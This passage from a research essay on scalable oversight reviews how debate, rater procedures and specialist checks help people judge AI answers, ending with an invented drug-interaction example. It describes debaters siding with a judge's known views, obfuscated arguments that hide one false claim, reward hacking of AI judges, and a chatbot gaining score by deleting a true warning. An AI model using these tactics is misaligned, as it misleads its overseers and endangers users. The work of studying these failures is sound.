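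In Rahman's single-adviser sessions, judges switched answers 75% of the time when the adviser argued against a wrong initial answer, and 51% of the time when it argued against a correct one. Judges therefore usually accepted a correct claim even if they had initially disagreed with it, which is evidence against a strong penalty for unexpected content. They were also too easily persuaded by false claims. However, the adviser had three rounds to make its case and could cite sources, whereas an unusual point in a chatbot's answer may get a single sentence.

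Neither experiment measured whether debate brings out missing considerations. The closest evidence comes from reading-comprehension studies in which the debaters could see a passage that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate can beat a single adviser there because the debaters reveal evidence from the passage. But a debater only gains from evidence that supports its own side. If one AI has to argue that a cough is asthma and the other that it is an infection, neither has a reason to mention that some blood pressure drugs cause coughs. To bring out such points, the second AI would have to argue that the first AI's answer is incomplete, without having to defend a specific alternative.

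Debaters may also avoid unfamiliar points if they know what the judge believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's persona rather than the one they had originally favored. The second speaker also had an advantage. Carro and colleagues avoided both problems by hiding the judges' opinions from the debaters and having both sides write at the same time.

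A more basic objection is that a flaw can be hard to find in a long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a problem into many smaller claims so that exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the mistake. A judge who has time to check only ten of 100 claims at random will find the false one only 10% of the time. A judge who responds by distrusting every long argument will also reject correct ones that are unfamiliar. The proposed solution is to have the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. This design is theoretical, and human judges haven't tried it.

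Shorter arguments leave less room to hide a flaw, but also less room to explain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models using debates judged by an AI. They expect models to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses if the debaters are unrestricted. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but made it harder for a critic to explain a subtle error. An unfamiliar point also needs explaining, so a strict word limit probably favors claims the judge already accepts.

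### Changing how people review

One proposal that needs no AI assistance is for raters to list the considerations they expect before they read the answer, so that the answer doesn't influence their idea of what a complete one would contain. Thinking about criteria in advance helped shoppers a little, and listing facts before checking them helped LLM judges. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators wrote their own feedback on a story before seeing an AI's feedback. This was meant to make them read carefully, and the study didn't test whether they also noticed more omissions.

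Like a fixed rubric, the list could lead raters to penalize correct points that aren't on it, so they should use it only to find omissions. Verbalized sampling could help find less typical considerations to add to the list.

Asking raters what would change their minds is another untested proposal. The nearest experiment is in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), where 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, so neither group beat the AI. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Those who read both arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

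Looking up an AI's claims can backfire. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to read an AI's answer and then research it online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Half of the participants also had a list of questions to research, written by the AI, but they did no better than the rest (73% compared with 74%), and experts thought only about 40% of the questions were useful. A source check may work better if it covers one specific claim and the person doing it hasn't seen the AI's conclusion.

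Some raters don't know enough to give a meaningful score. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They also note that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". In Carro's experiment, 61.3% of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of the 27.6% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Letting unsure raters abstain could therefore make the remaining scores more accurate, but a threshold that high would have excluded most judgments.

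Raters may not abstain even when they should. McAleese's contractors could decline a task, and some clearly lacked the necessary knowledge, but they declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Offering "cannot judge" for each claim might work better, because a rater could still score the rest of the answer.

Another option is to make raters give a reason before they deduct marks. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes that one party write the critique of a research paper and another set the rating. In a trial, ChatGPT worked out the rating that best fitted each of four human reviews and checked the reviews against a list of common failings. Four reviews are too few to show whether this makes ratings fairer. If AI answers were rated this way, an odd remark would lose marks only if the rater could explain what is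 wrong with it.

When the rater can't judge a claim, a specialist often can. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) provides a statistical method for combining partial judgments from specialists, such as a heart specialist who can rule out a heart condition but can't give the right diagnosis. Automated source checks might also help. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with checking tools judged long factual answers more accurately than human annotators did. But only the AI annotators had the tools, so we don't know how much they would help people.

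### A drug interaction, step by step

Suppose a patient takes drug A for high blood pressure, and her doctor has just prescribed drug B for an infection. Both drugs are invented. Together they make about one patient in ten dizzy enough to risk a fall, and cause hearing loss in about one in 10,000. The patient asks a chatbot about the combination. It warns her about hearing loss but doesn't mention dizziness. A rater could assess its answer as follows:

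1. Before reading the answer, the rater lists the risks they would expect, which are dizziness and kidney damage.
2. The rater compares the answer with the list. Both risks are missing. The leaflet for drug B warns of dizziness but not kidney damage, so the rater deducts two marks for the first and none for the second.
3. Hearing loss isn't on the list, and the rater has never heard of it as a side effect. They choose "cannot judge" for that claim and note that an entry in a drug reference would convince them.
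4. An AI critic points out the missing dizziness and calls the hearing warning "unlikely". It gives no reason, so the rater deducts nothing for the warning. A second AI, whose job is to challenge the answer, asks for evidence, and the chatbot names a published case report.
5. A pharmacist receives the case report and one question, "Can drugs A and B together cause hearing loss?", but doesn't see the answer or the rater's opinion. The pharmacist confirms the risk, and the answer gains one mark.

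Nobody has tested this combination of steps, so the numbers below are invented too. In ordinary review, half of raters notice that dizziness is missing, and 36% deduct a mark for the hearing warning, as in the first section's table. With the full procedure, 90% notice the omission, and the pharmacist is right about hearing loss 95% of the time.

| Risks the answer mentions | Expected marks, ordinary review | Expected marks, full procedure |
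|---|---|---|
| Dizziness and hearing loss | −0.36 | +0.90 |
| Dizziness only | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing loss only | −1.36 | −0.90 |
| Neither | −1.00 | −1.80 |

In ordinary review, the chatbot could raise its score from −1.36 to −1.00 by deleting its true warning about hearing loss. With the full procedure, deleting the warning would lower its score by 0.90 marks, and the most complete answer scores highest. A false warning about hearing loss would also lower the score by 0.90 marks, because the pharmacist would usually reject it.

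Listing risks might take more time than the pharmacist's checks. If one in ten of 1,000 answers contains a claim that needs checking, and each check takes five minutes, the pharmacist works for a little over eight hours. If raters spend two minutes listing risks before every answer, they spend about 33 hours in total. Writing one list per question and reusing it for every answer to that question would save most of that time. Raters could also save the pharmacist's verdicts and consult them the next time an answer mentions hearing loss.

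The procedure also needs a rule for claims that even the pharmacist can't confirm or refute. If these never lose marks, a model can pad its answers with uncheckable warnings, and may even score higher because raters prefer longer answers. A small deduction for claims without a source would discourage this, but it would also penalize correct claims that nobody has documented yet.
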